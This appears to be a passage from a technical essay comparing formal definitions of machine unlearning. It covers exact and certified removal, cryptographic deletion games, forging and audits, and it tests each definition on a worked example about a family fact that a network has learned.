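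So a network that retains information about a fact without using it may have forgotten the fact in the everyday sense, but it hasn't erased it. Requiring zero mutual information would rule out any such residue, but it would also fail a network whose only trace of the birthday is encrypted beyond anyone's ability to read. Requiring zero usable information is more sensible, provided that the auditor states which decoders the requirement covers. When better decoders appear, a company can repeat the test on weights it has kept private, but it can't withdraw weights it has published.

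## Forgetting defined as matching a network that never saw the data

Most formal definitions of machine unlearning compare the network with one retrained without the forget set. The retrained network shows how much anyone could learn about the forget set from a network that never trained on it, so the definitions don't have to list the decoders that must fail to recover the data.

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that forget data "completely and quickly". They counted a deletion as successful if the system then gave the same outputs as if the example had never been there, according to *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023). Cao and Yang's method, which Xue and colleagues describe, suits learning algorithms that use the data only through a few sums. For instance, to delete a person from an average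 height, one subtracts that person's height from the total, lowers the count by one and divides again.

"The same outputs" is ambiguous when training is partly random, because two runs on identical data give different networks. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore compare probabilities. One of them had received an email from the UK Biobank, which holds the genetic and medical records of half a million people, saying that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Let D be the training data, $D_{-i}$ the same data without example i, and A the training procedure. A deletion operation U has to satisfy

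$$U(D, A(D), i) \overset{d}{=} A(D_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ and } i,$$

where the symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. If 3% of retraining runs produce a certain kind of network, then 3% of deletions have to produce it too. This is exact unlearning.

Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so the only difficulty is the computation it takes. Ginart and colleagues found a faster way for k-means clustering, which sorts data into k groups around k centres. Their program rounds each centre to a point on a random grid. Removing one example from a large group barely moves the centre, so the rounded centre usually stays where it was. The program checks this against records saved during training and retrains only if the rounded centre would have changed. This method and a second one made deletion more than 100 times faster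 on average across six datasets. For neural networks, developers can use a scheme called SISA, in which they train separate networks on separate parts of the data and combine the outputs. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the network that was trained on it.

In k-means, an exact deletion often leaves the centres unchanged. Exact deletion also does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that a learner that outputs its whole training set can support it.

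### Almost matching

Exact unlearning takes too much computation for most large networks, but a looser definition must require more than new weights that are close to those of a retrained network. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a case in which each training example affects only its own weight, and that weight stays at exactly 0 if the example is missing. If an approximate deletion leaves the weight at 0.001, the new weights are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who looks at them can tell that the example was there.

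Their definition, certified removal, compares probabilities instead. Let T be any set of networks, $P_{\text{un}}(T)$ the probability that unlearning produces a network in T, and $P_{\text{re}}(T)$ the probability that retraining does. For every T, the definition requires

$$P_{\text{un}}(T) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P_{\text{re}}(T) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{re}}(T) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P_{\text{un}}(T) + \delta.$$

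$\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is roughly the chance that this limit fails. When both are zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning. Ginart and colleagues had already suggested an approximate definition of this kind, and *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) adopted it. It is now usually called $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning.

The same limits apply to anything a network outputs, because no calculation on the weights can make the two cases easier to tell apart. Take $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If an output has a probability of 0.02 under retraining, its probability after unlearning is at most

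$$e^{0.5} \times 0.02 + 0.01 \approx 0.043.$$

The second inequality gives a lower limit of about 0.006. Applying both inequalities to an output and to its absence gives these ranges:

| Probability under retraining | Lowest allowed after unlearning | Highest allowed after unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The last row fits the page about Camila, where 85 in 100 networks retrained without the page still named Wyatt as her child, compared with 90 in 100 trained with it. An unlearned network has to name Wyatt at least 74% of the time, so a method that removed the fact would break the guarantee. The original rate of 90% is also within the range, so for this answer alone, the company could leave the network unchanged.

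Guo and colleagues achieve certified removal for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights with the lowest error. To delete an example, their method uses the slope and curvature of the error to calculate new weights that should have the lowest error on the remaining data. The calculation is exact if the error is the squared difference between prediction and target. For other kinds of error, the new weights are slightly off, and the direction of the discrepancy can reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues hide this information by adding a random term to the error before the original training. The discrepancies can add up over repeated deletions, so a company can make only a limited number before it has to retrain.

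The inequalities come from differential privacy, which requires them to hold for the training procedure itself, on any two datasets that differ in one example. A network trained this way can "forget" any single example without changing, because no single example affected it much. But the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one example, the standard bound for 100 examples is 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, which limits almost nothing. Differential privacy also usually reduces accuracy a lot. It is sufficient for certified removal but not necessary. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored examples, keeps every example in full, but deleting one from storage removes its influence completely.

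### Guessing what was in the training data

Nobody can check these inequalities directly for a large network, because that would take a great many retraining runs. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) reports that researchers instead rely on substitutes such as membership inference attacks. These attacks guess whether a given example was in a network's training data, often from how small the network's error on it is.

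The guarantee limits how well such guesses can work. Suppose someone receives one network that is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained. Their chance of guessing correctly which it is can be at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

or about 63% for the values above, however clever the attack. A success rate well above this would prove that the guarantee does not hold. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one might succeed.

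A method that forgets too thoroughly can also leave data open to membership inference. If a network does much worse on Camila's page than on similar pages it never saw, the unusual error reveals that someone removed the page. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues therefore want the error on the forget set to be only as high as it would be after retraining. Their method, SCRUB, first pushes this error as high as possible and saves the network at each stage. To estimate the right level without retraining, they measure the final network's error on new examples of the same kind as the forget set, then go back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to it. When the aim is to remove a bias instead, they want the error to be as high as possible.

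An unlearning method can pass this test for one person and still harm another. Marino and colleagues mention the "onion effect", in which removing some examples exposes others that remain in the training data.

### Deletion in Bayesian updating

A reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem can delete data exactly, without retraining. Suppose the only candidates for Camila's child are Wyatt and Sloane, and they start out equally likely. Two independent pages name Wyatt, and each was nine times as likely to do so if Wyatt is the child as if Sloane is. The odds for Wyatt rise from 1:1 to 9:1 and then to 81:1, a probability of about 0.99. To delete the second page, the reasoner divides the odds by nine. This gives 9:1, a probability of 0.90, which is what the reasoner would have believed without reading that page.

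Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, give the general rule. For any hypothesis h,

$$\Pr[h \mid \text{retained data}] \propto \frac{\Pr[h \mid \text{all data}]}{\Pr[\text{deleted data} \mid h, \text{retained data}]},$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to".

They prove that only this result has no loss under a measure that compares the information before and after deletion. Deleting two pages in either order gives the same result as deleting both at once, which contraction does not guarantee.

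The rule also handles copies correctly. If the second page is a copy of the first, it was certain to name Wyatt once the first page did, whoever the child is. The reasoner therefore divides both candidates' probabilities by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

But the division fails if a page ruled out a hypothesis completely. Suppose the deleted page had made it impossible for Sloane to be the child. Sloane's probability and the number to divide it by are then both 0, and 0/0 is undefined, so the division can't recover how likely Sloane was before. In logic, giving up a belief raises the same problem. The agent has to readmit worlds it had excluded, and AGM needs a ranking of worlds to determine which ones.

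Forgetting is harder for a neural network than for the Bayesian reasoner, because ordinary training produces a single set of weights, with no record of how probable the alternatives were. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained network and the forget set, such as gradient ascent. In one example, a learner sets a cut-off at the lowest value with a positive label. Whether the positive values are 5, 7 and 12 or 5, 11 and 12, it keeps only the number 5. After the 5 is deleted, the cut-off should be 7 in the first case and 11 in the second, but the method receives the same inputs in both cases and cannot determine which is right.

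To handle every request to delete up to m examples, this learner would have to store an amount of information about the data proportional to m, but ordinary training keeps only one boundary point. For the support vector machine, a common linear classifier, Radić and colleagues prove that no such method can both give a fixed guarantee for all datasets and leave the classifier useful. So a learner that keeps little about its training data can be the hardest to make forget correctly, unless the company has kept the data or some other record of the training. These proofs concern guarantees for every possible dataset, so a method may still do well on a particular one.

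### Deletion as a problem in cryptography

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), by the cryptographers Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, applies a similar standard to everything a company stores. Under its definition, a "data collector" complies with a deletion request if no outside observer can tell afterwards whether the data was ever there. Ordinary databases easily fail this test. For example, if a company numbers its records in order of arrival, deleting number 17 leaves a gap between 16 and 18. The definition therefore favours history-independent storage, which does not reveal the order in which records were added or removed. The paper shows that a company can combine such storage with Ginart and colleagues' deletion operation to maintain a trained model while honouring deletion requests.

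Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this definition combines deletion with secrecy. If a website has shown Camila's page to visitors, those visitors know that it existed, so the site could never comply, even by deleting the page. They propose a weaker definition that doesn't require privacy. History-independent storage satisfies the weaker definition, and adding a strong privacy requirement makes it equivalent to the original. The weaker version seems more reasonable for erasure, because a company can control what it still holds but not what other people have already seen.

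Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn the comparison with retraining into a game between a challenger and an adversary, as cryptographers do when they define a secure code:

1. The challenger tells the adversary exactly how its training and unlearning methods work.
2. The adversary chooses the training data.
3. The challenger trains a network on the data and gives it to the adversary.
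4. The adversary chooses the forget set.
5. The challenger makes two new networks, one by unlearning and one by retraining, and hands them over in random order.
6. The adversary guesses which is which.

A method achieves computational unlearning if no efficient adversary can win with probability more than negligibly above one half. "Negligibly" means the advantage shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^k$ for every k, where $\lambda$ is a number the challenger can raise to make the game more secure. In the white-box version the adversary sees the weights of the two new networks, and in the black-box version it can only query the networks. The challenger could win by retraining twice, so Brimhall and colleagues add conditions on computation and performance to exclude trivial solutions.

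They played the game with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using three unlearning methods without formal guarantees and a fourth, certified deep unlearning, which extends Guo and colleagues' approach to neural networks. The adversary won more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and more often when the set was larger. When the forget set was an entire class of pictures, it won every time. In one strategy, the adversary ran a membership inference attack on both networks. The methods without guarantees had mostly driven the attack's score below that of the retrained network, so the adversary could identify the unlearned network by its lower score. In the other strategy, it compared both networks' outputs with those of the original network, since the unlearned one usually stayed closer to it.

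With this second strategy, the adversary identified certified deep unlearning in every trial, at noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1. This does not contradict the certificate, which compares the new network with a retrained one for someone who has only the new network. The adversary in the game also has the old one. An attacker may well have both if a company publishes successive versions, and Brimhall and colleagues cite work in which people recovered deleted data by comparing the old and new networks.

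They also prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers pass the game, because deleting an example from storage gives exactly what retraining would. But they prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass if training is random. The adversary has the original network and knows the method, so it can run the method itself and check which of the two networks matches the result. SSD, certified deep unlearning and several other methods therefore fail, regardless of how they handle the data.

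This theorem shows that passing the game requires more than forgetting. A company could retrain from scratch on the retain set, taking its random starting values from a scrambled version of the old weights. The new network never trained on the forget set, and nobody without the old weights could distinguish it from any other retrained network. The adversary still wins, because it has the old weights and can repeat the calculation. Passing the game is strong evidence of forgetting, but failing it does not show that anything from the forget set remains in the network.

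Another theorem concerns a challenger that leaves the network unchanged and uses differential privacy, adding noise to the network's answers to hide what it learned. To pass the black-box game this way, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ must both be negligible. Because the adversary may name the whole training set as the forget set, the noisy answers must be indistinguishable from those of an untrained network, which makes the network useless. Brimhall and colleagues note that this may not apply when the noise is added during training.

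### The same weights from different data

All these definitions describe a procedure, but an auditor usually has only one network to examine. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that an auditor cannot tell from the network alone whether a company has unlearned anything, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights.

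Training usually takes a small batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose Camila's page would raise a certain weight by 0.4 and another page in the batch would raise it by 0.2, for an average of 0.3. Two other pages that would raise it by 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average, so a batch without Camila's page could have produced the same change. Matching every weight of a large network is much harder, but a near match is good enough, because an auditor who repeats the calculation has to tolerate the small differences between results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacement batches exist under realistic assumptions and find them in experiments with standard networks.

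Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A company could put such replacements in its training records and seem to have retrained the network without changing any weights. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a company can show an auditor only that it ran a particular algorithm.

This is a decisive objection to any definition that requires only that *some* training run without the page could have produced these weights. It is less damaging to Ginart and colleagues' definition, which depends on how often retraining would produce them. A sequence of batches picked to imitate Camila's page may be extremely unlikely when batches are drawn at random. Thudi and colleagues reply that one can adjust the probabilities of the batches until the two distributions match, but this changes the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed. Forging does show that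 training records are poor evidence, even under a sound definition.

Kurmanji and colleagues report the criticism that matching is not necessary either. Retraining with different settings, such as a different step size, produces different networks. A method can therefore fail because it does not match one way of retraining, even though it matches another that is equally reasonable. A company can answer this by naming its retraining procedure in advance, but the verdict still depends on that choice.

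Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, offer a condition that one can check on a single network. For some simple networks that sort examples into two classes, long training leads towards weights that are a sum of contributions from the training examples. In the linear case,

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its class (1 or −1) and $\lambda_i$ is never negative. After unlearning, the weights should come close to a sum of this form over the retain set alone, and still classify each of those examples by a sufficient margin. One step of gradient ascent on example r subtracts a multiple of $y_r x_r$, so a step of the right size removes that example's contribution. If the examples have little in common with one another, this hardly affects the rest. Melamed and colleagues prove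 that the result approximately meets the condition, for linear models and for small networks with two layers. A network that fails the condition cannot resemble a retrained one, but passing it is not proof of a match. The theorem also needs examples that are nearly unrelated, which sentences about one family are not.

### Data or facts

The retrained network is a standard for data. If it still knows c from other pages, the unlearned network has to know c too.

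Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept this consequence in *Position*, a paper about the use of the term "machine unlearning". They argue that if the retain set contains the information, a correctly unlearned network should be able to answer from data it is allowed to use. A company that wants the network not to output c, whatever its source, is setting a policy about outputs, and someone has to decide how far that policy extends. A policy against outputting "Paris is the capital of France", for example, might or might not cover "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France".

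Sometimes the data-based standard requires more than the loss of specific facts. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains a network, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's network. After a deletion request, the network might stop reproducing the solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them. If a network retrained without the solutions would lack this ability, the unlearned network must lose it too. Yoon and colleagues therefore want auditors to use new problems to test for such wider effects, and to compare the results with those of a retrained network or the best available substitute, such as a version saved before the disputed data was added.

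Triantafillou and colleagues try to extend the standard from data to concepts. Let S be the forget set that someone hands over, and $S^{\text{full}}$ the complete set of training examples that show a certain concept or behaviour. Untraining, the removal of the given examples' influence, should give a network indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S)$. Unlearning, in their sense, should give one indistinguishable from

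$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

even though the method receives only S. It has to generalize from a few examples of the behaviour to the rest, much as learning does.

Untraining and unlearning coincide when S contains every example of the behaviour. They differ most when S contains only typical examples that the network did not memorize, because untraining can then leave the network almost unchanged, while unlearning requires a large change. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which untraining methods were adequate when the developer could list all the corrupted training data, but failed badly when the developer had found only some of it. A membership inference attack on the forget set might find no trace of the given examples while the network still retains everything they represent, so a failed attack can support a claim of untraining but not one of unlearning.

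For c, the new definition depends on which pages belong to $S^{\text{full}}$. If the set contains only the pages that state c, a network retrained without them may still deduce c from a and b. To prevent this, the set must also include every page that supports a, or every page that supports b. As in deep unlearning, someone has to choose between a and b, but here the choice means leaving out whole pages, which may contain much else worth keeping. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that for large language networks, the examples in a forget set may not come from the training data. They also exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, which come from so many examples that no subset is the obvious one to leave out.

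### Which of them to call unlearning

Both 2026 papers object to using "unlearning" for two different problems, but they assign the word to opposite ones. Triantafillou and colleagues keep it for concepts, because learning means improving on new cases, not only on the training examples. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining. Ginart and colleagues' successors have used the term this way, and this usage fixes what counts as success. Yoon and colleagues would accept an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning", if each qualifier came with its own guarantee and standard of comparison.

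Yoon and colleagues' proposal is closer to the older literature, while Triantafillou and colleagues' is closer to what most people mean when they ask a network to unlearn something. The choice of word matters less than the standard of comparison, which researchers often omit. TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, originally compared each unlearned network with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers dropped the comparison and counted a method as successful if the network no longer gave the right answers. On that measure, a network that refuses every question gets a perfect score, although a retrained network would answer some of them.

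Under their terminology, much of the work on language networks would need a new name. Gradient ascent and NPO would count as suppression, methods that scramble internal representations as obfuscation, and training a network to say "I don't know" as refusal. Removing c from a network whose retain set contains a and b would not count as machine unlearning. It could under Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, provided someone can say which pages $S^{\text{full}}$ contains.

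## Cases on which the definitions disagree

A network can satisfy one definition of forgetting and fail another even when no one has made a technical mistake. Six hypothetical networks show where this happens. Five of them replace an original network that had learned a, b, c and the family rule. In the original network's training data, one page stated c and other pages stated a and b. The forget set contains only the page that stated c.

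- The refusing network still stores everything but declines to name Camila's child. It withholds a as well, because a user could deduce c from a and b.
- The retrained network never trained on the page that stated c. It learned a and b from other pages and deduces c from them.
- The trimmed network has lost c and a. It keeps b and the rule, and answers that it doesn't know who Camila's child is.
- The reset network has new random weights.
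- The Sloane network is like the trimmed one, except that it confidently names Sloane as Camila's child.
- The uninformed network never trained on anything about this family. It picks a name at random.

The verdicts depend on a few assumptions. The readout lists the network's answers to English questions, and the family rule if the network applies it. Deep unlearning treats that rule as fixed. The limit on answers covers the same English questions and allows for the rate of guessing. For the information definition, an experimenter repeats the training many times, each time drawing the child from 100 names. Xavier is always Camila's husband and the father of whichever child is drawn, so a and c change from run to run while b stays the same.

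| Network | Contraction | Variable forgetting | Deep unlearning | Limit on answers | Zero information | Matching retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Retrained | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Trimmed | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reset | no | no | yes | yes | yes | depends on the version |
| Sloane | no | no | yes | yes | depends on the choice of name | no |
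| Uninformed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The refusing network passes contraction and deep unlearning because both definitions apply to the readout, and this readout contains only answers. The readout lists b and the rule for both the refusing network and the trimmed network. If a readout decoded the refusing network's activations, it might also list a and c, and the network would then fail both definitions.

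Most people who ask for c to be removed would be happy with the trimmed network but not the retrained one. Under matching retraining, however, the retrained network passes and the trimmed one fails, because it has lost a, which the retain set states. The trimmed network could pass if the forget set also contained the pages that state a. It also fails variable forgetting, because a does not mention c and so should have survived. It passes the information definition in this experiment, but might not if the marriage also varied from run to run, because b could then be a clue to c.

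The reset network fails contraction because it has lost knowledge that played no part in deriving c, such as the capital of France. What it lost about the family is not the problem, since giving up a, b, c and the rule together can be a legitimate contraction. Deep unlearning and the limit on answers still accept the network because they measure damage to other knowledge separately.

Whether the reset network matches retraining depends on the standard of comparison. It fails under Ginart and colleagues' definition, because training on the retain set would almost never produce an untrained network. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires the result to resemble the output of some procedure that uses only the retained data. The reset network passes, because a procedure that returns random weights without using any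 data qualifies. Radić and colleagues compare the unlearned network with a retrained one that has been through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. A procedure that always resets the weights would pass this test too, so they also require that a request to delete nothing leave the network nearly unchanged. Resetting violates that condition.

For the Sloane network, the verdict on information depends on how the engineer chose the false name. If the engineer drew it from all 100 names, it carries no information about the true one. If the engineer drew it from the 99 wrong names, it rules out one candidate, which is worth

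$$\log_2 100 - \log_2 99 \approx 0.014 \text{ bits}.$$

But if the engineer always took the name just before the true one on an alphabetical list, anyone who knows this can work out the child's name, and the weights carry all 6.6 bits. In all three cases, the network's answer is false, and the network fails contraction because it has gained a belief.

The uninformed network passes every test but has forgotten nothing, because it never knew c. Its readout contains nothing about the family, so contraction and variable forgetting leave it unchanged. Its training data never included the page about Camila, so retraining it without that page would change nothing. None of the definitions includes the ordinary requirement that the system once knew the fact.

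### Which definitions imply which

Six definitions give thirty possible implications from one to another, and most of them fail. If any row of the table has a "yes" under one definition and a "no" under another, the first does not imply the second. The retrained network alone shows that matching retraining implies none of the other five definitions. The refusing network shows that a limit on answers implies neither zero information nor a match with retraining.

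The last counterexample is a network that keeps a and b but has lost c and the rule, so it never outputs the name of Camila's child. This is exactly what variable forgetting requires, and it is also a legitimate contraction. But a user who supplies the rule can deduce c, so the network fails deep unlearning. Its weights still determine the drawn name through a, so it fails zero information too. It doesn't match retraining either, because a retrained network would have the rule.

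Together, these networks refute 24 of the 30 implications. The other six hold under certain conditions.

**From variable forgetting to contraction.** If the network knew c, forgetting the symbol c gives the same result as contraction by an agent that ranks worlds by how few atomic sentences change truth value.

A system that meets any of the three logical definitions (variable forgetting, contraction or deep unlearning) also meets the limit on answers for the questions in the readout, provided that the readout lists every sentence those answers reveal more often than the limit allows. This is because, under each definition, c does not follow from the readout and so is not on the list. The system may still reveal c too often when asked questions outside the readout, such as those in other languages.

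**From zero information to the limit on answers.** Let Y be the drawn name, W the weights and G the name the network gives in reply to some question. The network computes G from the weights, the question and perhaps some new random numbers. If W is independent of Y, and whoever asks the question does not use Y in choosing it, then G is independent of Y too. Therefore

$$\Pr[G = Y] = \sum_y \Pr[G = y]\,\Pr[Y = y] = \frac{1}{100}\sum_y \Pr[G = y] \leq \frac{1}{100}.$$

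No question can do better than chance, in any language and with any wording. A small amount of information allows only a small improvement. If the weights carry I bits about the name, Pinsker's inequality limits the chance of a correct answer to

$$\frac{1}{100} + \sqrt{\frac{I \ln 2}{2}},$$

or about 7% for 0.01 bits.

The converse fails because a network could store the drawn name and still reply to every question with a random name from the list. Its answers would be right 1% of the time, but its weights would contain all 6.6 bits. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) found milder cases in real networks, which *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls "shallow unlearning".

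Zero information implies deep unlearning, except when c follows from the network's answers by accident. Any name deduced from those answers is a guess based on the weights, and if the weights are independent of the true name, that guess is right at most one time in a hundred. The converse fails here too, because the refusing network passes deep unlearning even though its weights still contain all the information about the name.

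### When retraining leaves no information

Matching retraining does imply zero information if the retained data contain no information about the fact. A retrained network depends only on its retained data $D_r$ and on random numbers that have nothing to do with Y, so its weights cannot carry more information about Y than the data do:

$$I(Y; W) \leq I(Y; D_r).$$

The right side is zero if $D_r$ is independent of Y and 6.6 bits if $D_r$ includes a and b. In the second case, the retrained network in the table may carry all 6.6 bits.

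Sarmasarkar and colleagues give a short proof that an approximate match also limits what the result can reveal about the deleted page. Suppose two runs have the same retained data, but the deleted page named Wyatt in one and Sloane in the other. If unlearning satisfies the guarantee with $\delta = 0$, the probability of any result in either run is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of its probability under retraining. The probabilities in the two runs are therefore within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other, which is 1.22 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Someone who thought Wyatt and Sloane equally likely before seeing the result could become at most 55% confident in either of them afterward.

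The opposite implication fails for the reset and trimmed networks, although some papers assume it. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) reasons that an adversary cannot distinguish a network with no information about the forget set from a retrained one. The reset network has no such information, but anyone can tell it from a retrained network by asking for the capital of France.

Retained data can also come to depend on a deleted record after the fact was drawn. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an example with three people, who hold the numbers −2, 2 and either −1 or 1. A company publishes the total, which equals the third number. If it is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The one number left then reveals whether the deleted third number was −1 or 1.

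| Third person's number | First total | Numbers deleted | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The company recalculates the total exactly, as if the deleted numbers had never been there. But someone who sees only the new total, and knows how people reacted to the old one, can work out the third person's number. Similarly, if a network revealed that one person was in its training data and many members of that person's group then asked for deletion, the absence of their data could show which group the person belonged to.

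Chourasia and Shah also describe a company that keeps hidden records to speed up later deletions. Each network it publishes may reveal little enough about a deleted person to meet the guarantee, but a long series of networks can reveal everything. Chourasia and Shah conclude that matching retraining is not sufficient for deletion, and that it is not necessary either, since a network can be reset to a fixed untrained state. The reset network meets their own definition, which forbids hidden records and requires the new network to be hard to distinguish from one produced without the deleted record or any requests it influenced.

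### Maps of the definitions

Cryptographers have mapped the relations between definitions of deletion more fully than machine learning researchers have. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) propose a definition called deletion-as-control. After Alice asks for erasure, a company's stored state must have a plausible explanation based only on the messages other people sent. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, the company may keep his copy. They prove that history-independent storage satisfies this definition, and that Garg and colleagues' stricter definition, which also requires secrecy, implies it. They treat the retraining definitions as weakened forms of history independence. Some consider only a single output, and so do not restrict what the company does later.

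Their map also includes a counterexample to the claim that deletion-as-control implies the retraining standard. A company can train a network with differential privacy, delete the training data, and then ignore every deletion request. This satisfies deletion-as-control, but it can't satisfy the retraining standard indefinitely, because any useful network has to change once enough people have withdrawn their data.

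Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, sort the definitions by whether perfect retraining satisfies them. The definitions that it satisfies can allow a deletion to expose people who did not ask for one. Suppose a company publishes the median of 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12, which is 8. When the person with 12 leaves, the company updates the median to 5, the lower of the two middle values, and so reveals someone else's number. For one specially constructed task, a few people could reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting their own records one at a time. The existing definitions that perfect retraining does not satisfy, including Chourasia and Shah's, are so strict that a company could not publish an exact sum and keep it up to date. The paper's own definition requires that deletions reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original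 result and the deleted records reveal.

That result matters for choosing between definitions because a definition can protect the person who asked for deletion, the people who did not, or both. None of the six columns in the table tests for harm to people who did not ask for deletion.

### What an outside examiner can check

The limit on answers and the central condition of deep unlearning apply to a single network. The other definitions need something to compare that network with, such as its earlier answers or a set of retrained networks.

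| Definition | What the examiner needs | What would refute the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on answers | Permission to ask questions, and the rate of guessing | A question that reveals c too often |
| Deep unlearning | The network's answers, and a list of rules | A deduction of c from those answers |
| Contraction | Answers from before and after | c still follows, a new belief, or a needless loss |
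| Variable forgetting | Answers from before and after | A change in any consequence that does not mention c |
| Zero information | The weights, and facts that someone drew at random | A decoder that beats guessing |
| Matching retraining | The data, the training procedure and usually many runs | A test that distinguishes unlearned networks from retrained ones |

Earlier answers are needed because a readout without c looks the same whether the network lost c or never knew it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* likens asking questions to testing a program from the outside, and inspecting a network's internals to reading its source code. Inspection is the stronger test, but even the complete weights do not show what the network knew last year, or whether it matches the result of retraining, since the same weights can result from different data.

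Members of the public can test whether their data has been forgotten by adding a distinctive mark to it, waiting until a network reacts to the mark, requesting deletion, and then checking whether the reaction is gone. However, Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest company can cheat such tests. It could, for example, suppress the reaction to the mark and leave everything else in place.

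With the company's cooperation, an examiner can test more directly whether unlearning matches retraining. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide some of the data into batches and secretly choose half of them at random. They train a network on the chosen half together with the retained data, unlearn the chosen half, and have a program guess from the resulting network which batches it was trained on. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses should be right about half the time. From several runs, they calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ at a set confidence level. On image and text data, methods with a mathematical guarantee gave very low bounds, while those without one often gave bounds above 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 offers no protection, because it lets two probabilities differ by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

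A low value, like any other failed attack, doesn't confirm the claim. The audit also requires repeated training and unlearning, which takes too much computation for the largest networks.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tries to give users evidence of deletion by comparing the original network with the unlearned one. In its audit, forgotten examples should look clearly different from retained ones. None of the eleven existing methods it tested achieved this while also forgetting well, preserving knowledge and resisting membership inference. The aims conflict because a visible difference that gives a user evidence of deletion can also show a stranger whose data the company deleted. The paper's solution builds the difference into the network and hides it from ordinary users, so that only an auditor with internal access can see it. The difference is useful evidence that the company did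 something to those examples, but the company could produce it without removing the facts.

Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a company gives a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program. An examiner could then check the procedure without trusting the company's training records. Such a proof might establish that the company left the page stating c out of the training data for the retrained network in the table, but that network would still output "Wyatt" when users asked who Camila's child is.
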